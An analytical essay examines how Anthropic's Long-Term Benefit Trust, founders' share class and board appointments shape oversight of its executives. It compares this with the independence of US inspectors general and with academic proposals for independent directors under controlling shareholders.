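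The number of directors the Trust could elect rose as time passed and as Anthropic raised more money. The company promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried arrangement and thought that a young company often works best with fewer people to satisfy.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust has no vote on most other shareholder matters and no economic rights, such as a claim to dividends. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Trust's Class T stock is now a single share with no expiry date.

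The Trust's power to remove directors matters as much as its power to elect them. If it could only elect them, a director might begin to side with management once she had her seat. A Trust-appointed director must instead keep the trustees' confidence to stay on the board, and the chief executive cannot simply drop her from the next list of nominees.

The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. They hold no equity in Anthropic, so a rushed product launch that doubled the share price would not make them richer. In Israel's reform of executive pay, by contrast, the shareholders who gained a veto had their own money at stake. Trustees must be motivated by conscience, reputation and their legal duty to use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances profit with its public mission.

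### What the trustees can do with their votes

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders, but they exercise most of their power through the directors they choose.

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They cannot order the company to stop, but they can urge the executives to wait and ask the directors they appointed to intervene. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can overrule Amodei or dismiss him. This process might take weeks, and the model could be in use by then. Threatening to replace the directors could work faster, but only if the executives believe the trustees would do it.

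It is also unclear who at the company decides on such a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the nonprofit has explicit authority to halt a release.

The Trust gets advance notice of some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's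 own account of the Trust mentions only a right to notice, so the board would probably have to do any blocking.

### How each director got a seat

The table lists the full board after Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026 and shows who elected each director under the rules that applied before the stock market listing.

| Director | Joined | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Founding, 2021 | Holders of common stock |
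| Daniela Amodei, president | Founding, 2021 | Holders of common stock |
| Yasmin Razavi, venture investor | 2023 | Investors holding preferred stock |
| Jay Kreps, software executive | 2024 (left on May 22, 2026) | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | February 13, 2026 | Probably the Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | April 14, 2026 | The Trust |

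When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. That means at least four of the seven, but Anthropic had identified only three as Trust appointees. When it announced Liddell's appointment, Anthropic didn't say who had made it. The LessWrong analysis attributes his appointment to the Trust by elimination. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first drew the same conclusion, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as the fourth.

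If Liddell held the fourth seat, the Trust had chosen four people from outside the company. If Daniela Amodei held it, the majority included the company's president, who is the chief executive's sister. The Trust could still have removed her, but few people would expect her to act as an independent check on her brother. The later description of the board on LessWrong suggests that Liddell held the seat.

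The majority lasted 38 days. Kreps left on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest himself. Dario Amodei could therefore have prevailed in most votes with the support of only his sister and Razavi. Even without his tie-breaking vote, a motion to dismiss him would have failed on a tie.

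The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, but on October 7, after four and a half months, it was still empty. They may have been looking for the right person or waiting for the new rules that would come with the listing. Either way, they did not seem worried about leaving the deciding vote with the man their directors were supposed to oversee.

An earlier version of the charter required certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom the preferred investors had elected. Four out of seven is 57%, so the Trust's four directors would have needed a fifth vote or Razavi's consent on these matters. The charter in force in October no longer contained this rule, although other private agreements might still give the investors' director some special powers.

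### The founders elect the rest

The listing in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. Anthropic created a single Class F share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes.

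The public can decide an election only when the founders are divided. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the public's votes. Suppose three founders support a candidate, three oppose her and one abstains, while 70% of the public's votes are in her favour. She then gets 70% of the Class F votes too and wins.

Before the listing, investors with preferred stock could elect one director. Now the Trust elects four directors, keeping its right to a majority, and the founders can elect the other three. The loss of the investors' seat is a step backwards for anyone worried about a board that defers to its chief executive, because Dario Amodei, who holds that job, is one of the seven founders who will choose the seat's next occupant.

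The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing. Ordinary shareholders would gain real influence over the seats that the Trust doesn't fill, but would need several years to replace all of those directors.

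### What co-option misses at Anthropic

Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company was founded, so every director who joined the board later counts as co-opted. If Daniela Amodei was on the board from the start, five of the seven directors in April 2026 were co-opted, a share of 0.71. The next table groups the same seven directors by how they got their seats, with Liddell counted as the Trust's choice.

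| Route to the board | Directors | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| On the board since the founding | 2 | 0.29 |
| Joined later, elected by investors | 1 | 0.14 |
| Joined later, chosen by the Trust | 4 | 0.57 |

By this measure Anthropic is well above the average of 0.47 among listed American companies and close to the 0.78 at OpenAI's business, counting Altman's tenure from 2019. No independent director predated the chief executive. On these numbers alone, Anthropic's board looks about as compliant as OpenAI's.

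But co-option is only a proxy for the chief executive's influence over appointments, and Amodei had no vote on four of the five co-opted directors. The trustees elected those four and can remove them. If the four were not counted as co-opted, only Razavi would be, and co-option would fall to 0.14. If Daniela Amodei held the fourth Trust seat instead, the Trust would have chosen only three of the co-opted directors, and not counting those three would give 0.29.

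But subtracting them entirely overcorrects. The directors the Trust chose owe their seats to the trustees and depend on them for renewal, so they should be tougher than 0.71 implies. However, they have served only under Amodei, and if that alone makes directors lenient, they could be nearly as lenient as any others.

Anthropic has also disclosed very little about how the Trust finds its candidates. In a press release, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called Liddell's judgement and experience "exactly what we seek on our board". This is weak evidence that management helped choose him, because a president can welcome a director she had no part in choosing. But if the trustees were picking from names that management had suggested, the chief executive would still in effect appoint some directors, as can happen at a company with an independent nominating committee.

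### Who picked the trustees

Anthropic's board, which included both Amodeis, chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing. So executives whom the Trust would eventually help to oversee took part in choosing its first trustees, though the Trust had little power then and Anthropic was much smaller.

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Somebody had to choose the first trustees, and the year of interviews suggests that the founders weren't looking for people they could control. But careful selection also makes it more likely that the trustees share the founders' outlook and sincerely agree with them about the hardest decisions.

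Originally, the trustees were to elect all later trustees. When it announced a new trustee in January, Anthropic (2026) added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", which could mean anything from a courtesy call to an informal veto. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic quoted him on his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" (LTBT is the Trust). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore spoke to at least one candidate before the appointment became public. Nothing suggests that the Amodeis rejected anyone, but an announcement would not mention a rejected candidate.

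| Trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, health charity executive, chair | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 | Before 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher | 2023 | Before 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson, head of an effective altruism organisation | 2023 | January 2026 |
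| Richard Fontaine, national security specialist | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former California judge | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke, former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Shah is the only trustee left from the group that the board picked. The company's direct influence has therefore faded, as it should on a body that chooses its own members. But Shah has chaired the Trust since it began and was there for every later appointment, so the founding group's views may have persisted even though most of its members have left.

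The Trust has also spent much of 2026 short of members. After Bahl and Robinson left in January, only Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar remained. If a simple majority is enough, two people could then have chosen most of the directors of a company that expected to be worth more than a trillion dollars. A body this small is easier for executives to get to know, and one trustee's departure can change its direction. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on July 9, which briefly brought the number to four.

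Cuéllar's departure in August left the Trust with three members again. He left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments. Anthropic said that he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company and that the remaining trustees would choose his successor. Stubbs's arrival in October brought the Trust back to four members, with one vacancy, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

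During Cuéllar's roughly seven months as a trustee, the Trust appointed Narasimhan, gained its majority on the board and lost it again. Cuéllar was one of at most three trustees when Narasimhan joined, and he then took a job under the executives Narasimhan was supposed to oversee. Anthropic's announcement gives no date for when discussions about the job began, so outsiders can't tell whether he made any decisions as a trustee after that point.

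There is some reason to think that he didn't join the Trust with a job in mind. In January he was planning to lead two academic programmes at Stanford from July. He was also clearly qualified for the post, having advised several presidents and helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models. The move doesn't show that he had been lenient as a trustee, but the other trustees now know that Anthropic may offer one of them a senior job. The ban on owning shares doesn't prevent such offers.

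The trustees' expertise has also changed. The first group included Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston thinks Christiano's successors cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control less well, while noting that Bernanke endorsed a book warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. At least one trustee needs to know enough to notice when executives are playing down a technical danger, though a trustee can choose a good director without being an alignment researcher.

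### Who can end the Trust?

In 2023 Anthropic described two ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could make ordinary adjustments with the agreement of either the board or the other shareholders. Under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because the stakes would be higher and there would be less need to experiment. The announcement did not give the percentages.

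AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the best-known argument that, if shareholders can overrule or abolish the Trust, its directors may be able to do only what shareholders will tolerate. AI Lab Watch also objects that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Trustees might avoid a fight they expected to end in the Trust's abolition.

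Abolishing the Trust looks somewhat harder under the charter. According to the LessWrong analysis, the charter contained no provision in October that let other shareholders override the Trust. Class T stock could become ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe therefore had to be in the separate agreement that governs the Trust, which was still private. Another private contract, the Voting Agreement, might have limited whom the Trust could appoint. Four days before Anthropic's public filing, Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

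Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see the shareholders' power to end the Trust as an advantage. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, illustrates their argument with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

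Fried's explanation is that nobody could easily remove the directors, so they had no reason to stop before they damaged both the owners and their own cause. He expects Anthropic's trustees to steer the company but back off if investors strongly object. On this view, a Trust that can be overruled will achieve more over time than one that provokes its own destruction. Fried accepts that nobody has tested this at Anthropic.

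The argument works best for commercial disputes. A trustee who wants the company to spend more on safety can reasonably settle for half. But if the trustees think a model could cause a catastrophe, backing off defeats the purpose of having them. Anthropic says it created the Trust for this kind of extreme case. The Ben & Jerry's example shows that a determined owner may get its way even without formal power to abolish the overseers.

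Fried and Reiter wrote before the listing, when it was mainly investors who could end the Trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Public shareholders appear to have much less power over the Trust than earlier investors did. If the founders hold the same share of the votes in a vote to overrule the Trust as they do in general ones, public shareholders could not win even a bare majority without them.

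Fried's argument depends on investors restraining overseers who might harm the business. If the founders and employees hold this power instead, the people restraining the overseers include the chief executive, the president and the staff who work for them. If the Trust's directors decided to dismiss Dario Amodei, he and his co-founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust, much as OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat the board that had dismissed him.

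The founders could not overrule the Trust alone, which is a real protection. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they might side with the trustees, particularly in a dispute about an unsafe model. A public campaign to overrule the Trust would also embarrass Anthropic, which presents the Trust as a safeguard. The critics are right that the Trust's power has limits, but in a quiet year it can choose most of the board without anyone's permission. It would need the support of a large part of the staff in a crisis, and nobody knows whether it would have that support.

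### Posts the Trust does not fill

Board committees do much of the work of overseeing risk. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the committee on safety and risk. Stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust, a body of outsiders, can elect most directors, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee. Her role matters less for the seats the Trust fills, since the Trust doesn't need to win a general shareholder vote to fill them.

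Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models. The officer is a member of staff, so presumably management makes the appointment and the board can intervene. The Trust's stated powers do not include making this appointment. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders and now belong to the founders' company that holds the Class F share.

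A co-founder has the standing to tell the chief executive unwelcome things and is much harder to intimidate than a junior compliance officer. But he has also worked beside the chief executive for years, owns a lot of stock and belongs to the management whose decisions he is checking. This officer is the least independent of Anthropic's overseers in how he is appointed, although he is probably the first to learn of a problem.

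### Has anyone opposed management?

There is no public record of a trustee, or a director chosen by the Trust, voting against Anthropic's management or resigning in protest. When their terms ended, Bahl and Robinson praised the company's leaders. Cuéllar went to work for them. Kreps left the board after two years with no public sign of a quarrel.

We can learn little from this record about whether the Trust works. Anthropic was a private company until November 2026 and did not have to publish its directors' votes. The trustees may have talked executives out of bad ideas before anyone put them to a vote, as Jiang and colleagues suspected tough directors in China had done. The Trust's directors were also known to hold a majority for only 38 days before the listing, so they had little time to outvote the others in a dispute.

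The backgrounds of the directors the Trust has chosen give a slight reason for doubt. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan have all run large companies, and in the Chinese data, chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely of all the professions to object. Chinese boards differ from Anthropic's in many ways, and someone who has run a heavily regulated drug company may be unusually good at questioning a launch. Still, the trustees have mostly picked people who have answered to a board themselves and may sympathise with a chief executive who does.

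The listing should make some disputes easier to see. Publicly traded American companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run. The rule does not cover trustees, so if one left in protest, the public would probably learn why only if the trustee chose to say.

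## What can weaken overseers who were appointed independently?

An overseer appointed by an outsider can still depend on the people she oversees. They may be able to end her term, cut her budget, keep information from her or offer her a better job. US inspectors general, who look for fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies, are a useful test case because they have similar powers but are appointed in two different ways.

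### Two routes to the same job

Congress created most of these posts through the Inspector General Act of 1978 and later amendments. It wanted to stop officials from being in charge of the people who audited their programmes. An inspector general audits and investigates, hires staff independently, and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The President appoints 35 with the Senate's consent, mostly at Cabinet departments and other large agencies. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly at smaller bodies such as the National Science Foundation. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, those at the smaller bodies generally have the same authority as the presidential appointees, but the agency heads who appoint them can also remove them.

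Gary Kepplinger, then GAO's general counsel, argued that an inspector general is more independent the further the appointer is from the agency. Others worry that presidential appointment makes the job political.

Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, compared how many audits 54 offices completed and how many investigations they closed from April 2005 to September 2015. Offices led by presidential appointees were more productive. But output also varied with who was President and how close the office was to the President, so these offices were not insulated from politics either.

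The finding fits Kepplinger's view but does not establish it, because large departments have more to audit and more people to do it. The counts also measure how much work an office did, not how willing it was to criticise the agency. An office could close a hundred small cases of expenses fraud without ever examining a programme the secretary favours.

### Who can remove the overseer?

Whoever appoints an inspector general can usually also remove them. The rules fall between removal without limits and removal only for cause, meaning misconduct or neglect of duty (Congressional Research Service, 2024). For 63 of the 70 posts, Congress must receive a written explanation 30 days before a removal, which gives it time to object. Congress tightened these requirements in 2022, after removals under Presidents Obama and Trump. President Biden removed one inspector general under the new rules in 2024.

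On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* puts the number at 17. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a two-sentence email cited "changing priorities", and the agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. Trump told reporters that he didn't know them, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their job.

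Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. If she did, he could give Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them 30 days later, and she did not consider losing those 30 days an irreparable harm. By the time she ruled, he had nominated replacements for four of the eight. Mark Lee Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector general who had not sued, told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the ruling would lead to better protections.

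Stronger protections for inspectors general have since become harder to write into law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President has unlimited power to dismiss members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The ruling concerned agency members, but it is now doubtful that Congress could require good cause for dismissing an inspector general whom the President appoints. Judge Reyes had paused the rest of the inspectors' lawsuit for their jobs and back pay until the Court decided *Slaughter*. In July Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

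The dismissals, which removed about half of the Senate-confirmed inspectors general in one day, show that a duty to give notice offers little protection if breaking it has no serious consequence. They also show that an overseer who is independent of one person can still depend on another. These inspectors general do not depend on the agency head for their posts, but they do depend on the President, who also chooses most agency heads.

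Some agency-appointed inspectors general are harder to remove. Where a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to the removal in writing, so a five-member commission needs four votes. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause, and only if seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the service's regulator agree. But since the June ruling, a President might get around such rules by first replacing a commission's members.

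Protection against removal also protects people who do the job badly. If the law allows removal only for cause, an agency may have to prove in court that an inspector general is lazy or incompetent, and it may decide to keep him instead.

Company directors face similar pressure. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) describes how the controlling shareholder of the food company Dole and a senior executive forced out a director who had opposed a share buyback the shareholder wanted. Delaware law gives some protection when a separate class of shares elects a director, because only that class can remove her without cause. Formal protection can still fail. No shareholder could vote out OpenAI's directors, but some lost their seats after dismissing Altman.

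### Renewal and the next job

Renewable terms can discourage overseers from criticizing, as they did among Chinese company directors in their first term. Most inspectors general don't need reappointment because their appointments have no end date. But the Postal Service's inspector general has a seven-year term and can be reappointed any number of times, and the Capitol Police's has a five-year term and can serve up to three.

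The usual remedy is a single long term, but the overseer must then leave just when she knows the organisation well, and nobody can keep her on for doing good work. Where a controlling shareholder chooses the directors, Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest setting both a minimum and a maximum period of service. The minimum stops him from quickly replacing a director who annoys him, and the maximum limits how long he can reward one who doesn't. A fixed period doesn't fully protect a director, because she may resign to avoid embarrassment if she senses that the shareholder won't support her again.

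A single term also makes an overseer's next job more important. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) challenges the usual practice of judging directors' independence by their past and present ties to a controlling shareholder. *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2025) reports Lin's finding that controlling shareholders often give independent directors senior jobs or board seats at their other companies.

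This matters most in a freezeout, when the controlling shareholder buys out all the other investors. The directors who negotiate the price will probably lose their seats, so the hope of reappointment no longer gives them a reason to please him. But he may have other posts to offer, while the outside investors will be gone and can't reward anyone for getting them a better price. Lin (2021) calls this an "asymmetric final period problem" and recommends closer scrutiny of relationships that begin after a deal.

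A cooling-off period would bar overseers from working for the company for a year or two after they leave their oversight role. It would have delayed Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management. But such a rule discourages candidates who need to earn a living afterwards, which favours people who are rich or near retirement. It also does little about jobs at other companies run by the chief executive's friends.

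### Pay and budgets

An agency head who set an inspector general's salary could offer a raise in exchange for a favorable report. Congress prevented this by setting a uniform salary rate in 1988 for most inspectors general appointed by the president, and a pay formula in 2008 for most of those appointed by agencies. The drawback is that nobody can offer higher pay to attract an exceptional candidate.

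Company boards usually set their own members' fees, so a chief executive has at most one vote on those fees. But a high fee, whoever sets it, makes a seat more painful to lose. The New York Stock Exchange's test of independence does not address this, because it excludes directors' fees.

An overseer with a secure salary may still lack the money to investigate. Suppose an inspector general asks for $50 million, the agency head proposes $45 million and the President requests $40 million. The President's budget must show Congress both the $50 million and the $40 million. If the inspector general thinks that $40 million would "substantially inhibit" the work, the budget must also include the inspector general's comments. Congress can restore the money but doesn't have to.

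The Congressional Research Service says that recent budget and staff cuts appear to have affected at least some inspectors general. It cites an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, which found that some offices issued far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. Fewer auditors, new leaders with different priorities, or caution among the inspectors general who kept their jobs could explain the drop.

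### Who supplies the information?

A director mostly sees the information management gives her. An inspector general can read the agency's records directly, issue subpoenas and take confidential complaints from employees. The agency head can't stop an audit, except in some cases to protect national security.

These powers can make officials more guarded. An official who expects an inspector general to read every memo may write fewer memos. When Congress passed the 1978 act, it expected tension between inspectors general and agency heads but thought the advantages far outweighed the risks. Boards can get some of the same access by hiring their own lawyers and experts and by talking to employees without the chief executive present. Executives may then become more guarded too, which is one argument for a friendly board.

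An overseer also depends on the people who gather and sort information. Some inspector general offices now reportedly have political appointees in management posts other than inspector general, a marked break with past practice. A deputy loyal to the administration could slow an inquiry even if the inspector general wanted to pursue it.

Inspectors general have the right to take complaints to Congress. Pasternak reports in *Undoing Accountability* that the inspector general for Homeland Security wrote to congressional oversight committees in early 2026 to warn them about the department. So at least one inspector general was still willing to criticise an agency openly after the dismissals.

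### Can the others outvote her?

A director who is free of all these pressures can still be outvoted, as most directors appointed by smaller shareholders in Italy are. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite Donald Clarke's observation that in China, executives and other directors have little reason to listen to independent directors who can't veto anything.

Giving such directors a majority would solve this, but it would also let them set the strategy of a company that someone else controls. Bebchuk and Hamdani instead propose that each company have at least two "enhanced-independence" directors, with a veto over decisions in which the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, such as selling his own property to the company. These directors would always be a minority, so the others could outvote them on ordinary business.

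### Directors whom outside investors can keep

The proposal treats a director's first appointment, renewal and removal as separate decisions. Each decision could require the agreement of the controlling shareholder alone, the outside investors alone, or both, which gives 27 possible arrangements. The table compares the arrangement Bebchuk and Hamdani favour with some that existed when they wrote.

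| Arrangement | First appointment | Renewal | Removal during a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American rule | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder | Controlling shareholder |
| United Kingdom | Both | Both | Controlling shareholder |
| Israel | Both | Outside investors | Both |
| American Stock Exchange rule of 1976 | Outside investors | Outside investors | Outside investors |
| Their proposal | Both | Outside investors | Outside investors, or at least both |

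Suppose the controlling shareholder has 60% of the votes. Under the proposal, a new director needs both his support and a majority of the other votes cast. If everyone votes, investors with just over 20% of the total can block her. When her term ends, those investors decide without him whether she stays.

Bebchuk and Hamdani would let the controlling shareholder veto an independent director's first appointment, so that outside investors can't force an unsuitable stranger on him. They would not let him veto her renewal, because he would use that power more effectively than the investors would use theirs. He knows how she behaved in private meetings and has enough at stake to pay attention, while the investors are scattered and see little of what she does. Since the investors could otherwise keep her indefinitely, the proposal may need a limit on total service. Israel allows three terms of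 three years.

Small details can undo these arrangements. In the United Kingdom, outside investors could only delay a director's appointment by rejecting it, because the company could hold an ordinary vote 90 to 120 days later, which the controlling shareholder could win. Italian investors could fill a seat without the controlling shareholder's consent, but he could remove that director during the term.

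Bebchuk and Hamdani want Delaware judges to defer to a committee's approval of a conflicted deal only if these specially elected directors gave that approval. A controlling shareholder could refuse to have such directors, but would then face closer scrutiny in court. The 2025 amendments to Delaware law instead protect most deals approved by directors whom the controlling shareholder can elect and remove.

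Bebchuk and Kastiel object that Delaware still requires a vote of the outside investors for freezeouts, partly because directors may be afraid to resist the controlling shareholder. Directors have the same reasons to please him in smaller deals, which large investors are less likely to notice. Bebchuk and Kastiel would require the outside investors' approval for any conflicted decision that already needs a shareholder vote, such as a change to the company's charter. For other conflicted decisions, approval by the specially elected directors would be enough.

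### Would such directors cause other problems?

Some worry that independently appointed directors would split the board into camps. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that people could make the same complaint about independent directors in general, and that unity is a poor goal when the controlling shareholder wants a deal at the other investors' expense. Their reply is convincing for a vote on such a deal. But the same directors also attend ordinary meetings, where suspicion left over from the last dispute could make it harder to agree on a budget.

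Managers may also speak less openly in front of directors who need outside investors' votes to keep their seats. Limiting those directors' veto power does not fully solve this problem, because a manager who fears they will later use an admission against him has a reason to keep quiet at every meeting.

The directors could also become loyal to the investor who proposed them. Suppose an investor with 8% of the shares proposes a director and wants to buy a factory from the company cheaply. She might help the investor, much as another director might help the controlling shareholder. The other outside investors can refuse to elect her, but only if they see the danger. Bebchuk and Hamdani consider requiring such directors to be independent of the investor who proposed them, but leave the question open. The investor's influence may also have benefits, since studies they cite found that where large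 shareholders had seats on the board, chief executives were paid less and their dismissals were more closely linked to performance.

In practice, investors may not use their power. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a study, co-written by Hamdani, that found large Israeli investors did not vote in director elections even when the law let them veto the controlling shareholder's candidates. In Italy, a 2013 study found rival lists of candidates in only 40% of elections. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that the possibility of a revolt deters serious abuse even if investors are usually passive. A body whose main job is choosing directors should be less passive, although Anthropic's trust left a seat empty for more than four months.

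Both men helped shape Israel's rules, Hamdani as chair of a government committee and Bebchuk as an adviser. They argue that directors respond to whoever can keep or remove them. This fits the Chinese evidence on reappointment, but it is mainly reasoning about incentives, and they don't test whether directors elected this way refuse more bad deals.

### Questions about any appointment

An outsider can check many of these points in public documents. For a listed American company, the most useful is the proxy statement, which the company sends to shareholders before they vote. Private companies publish much less, though American nonprofits usually file a tax return, Form 990, that lists their directors and what they earn. An outsider could answer several of the questions below by reading the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust, but the company was still keeping it private in October 2026.

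| Question | Listed American company | Federal inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Who suggested this person? | Proxy statement, though many leave it out | No regular document |
| Who made the appointment? | Charter and bylaws; announcement of the appointment | Senate nomination records, or the agency's announcement |
| Who decides on another term, and when? | Charter and bylaws | The law that created the post |
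| Who can remove her, and must they give a reason? | Charter, bylaws and state company law | Inspector General Act; written notice to Congress |
| Who sets her pay or budget? | Proxy statement's section on directors' pay | Inspector General Act; the President's annual budget |
| What jobs did earlier holders take? | Announcements by the company and by new employers | Announcements by new employers |
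| Can she get information without asking management? | Charters of the board's committees | Inspector General Act; half-yearly reports to Congress |
| Who can overrule her? | Company charter and committee charters | Inspector General Act, on when an agency head can stop an audit |
| Has anyone in the post objected publicly? | Form 8-K, which reports a director's resignation over a disagreement | Audit reports on oversight.gov; letters to Congress |
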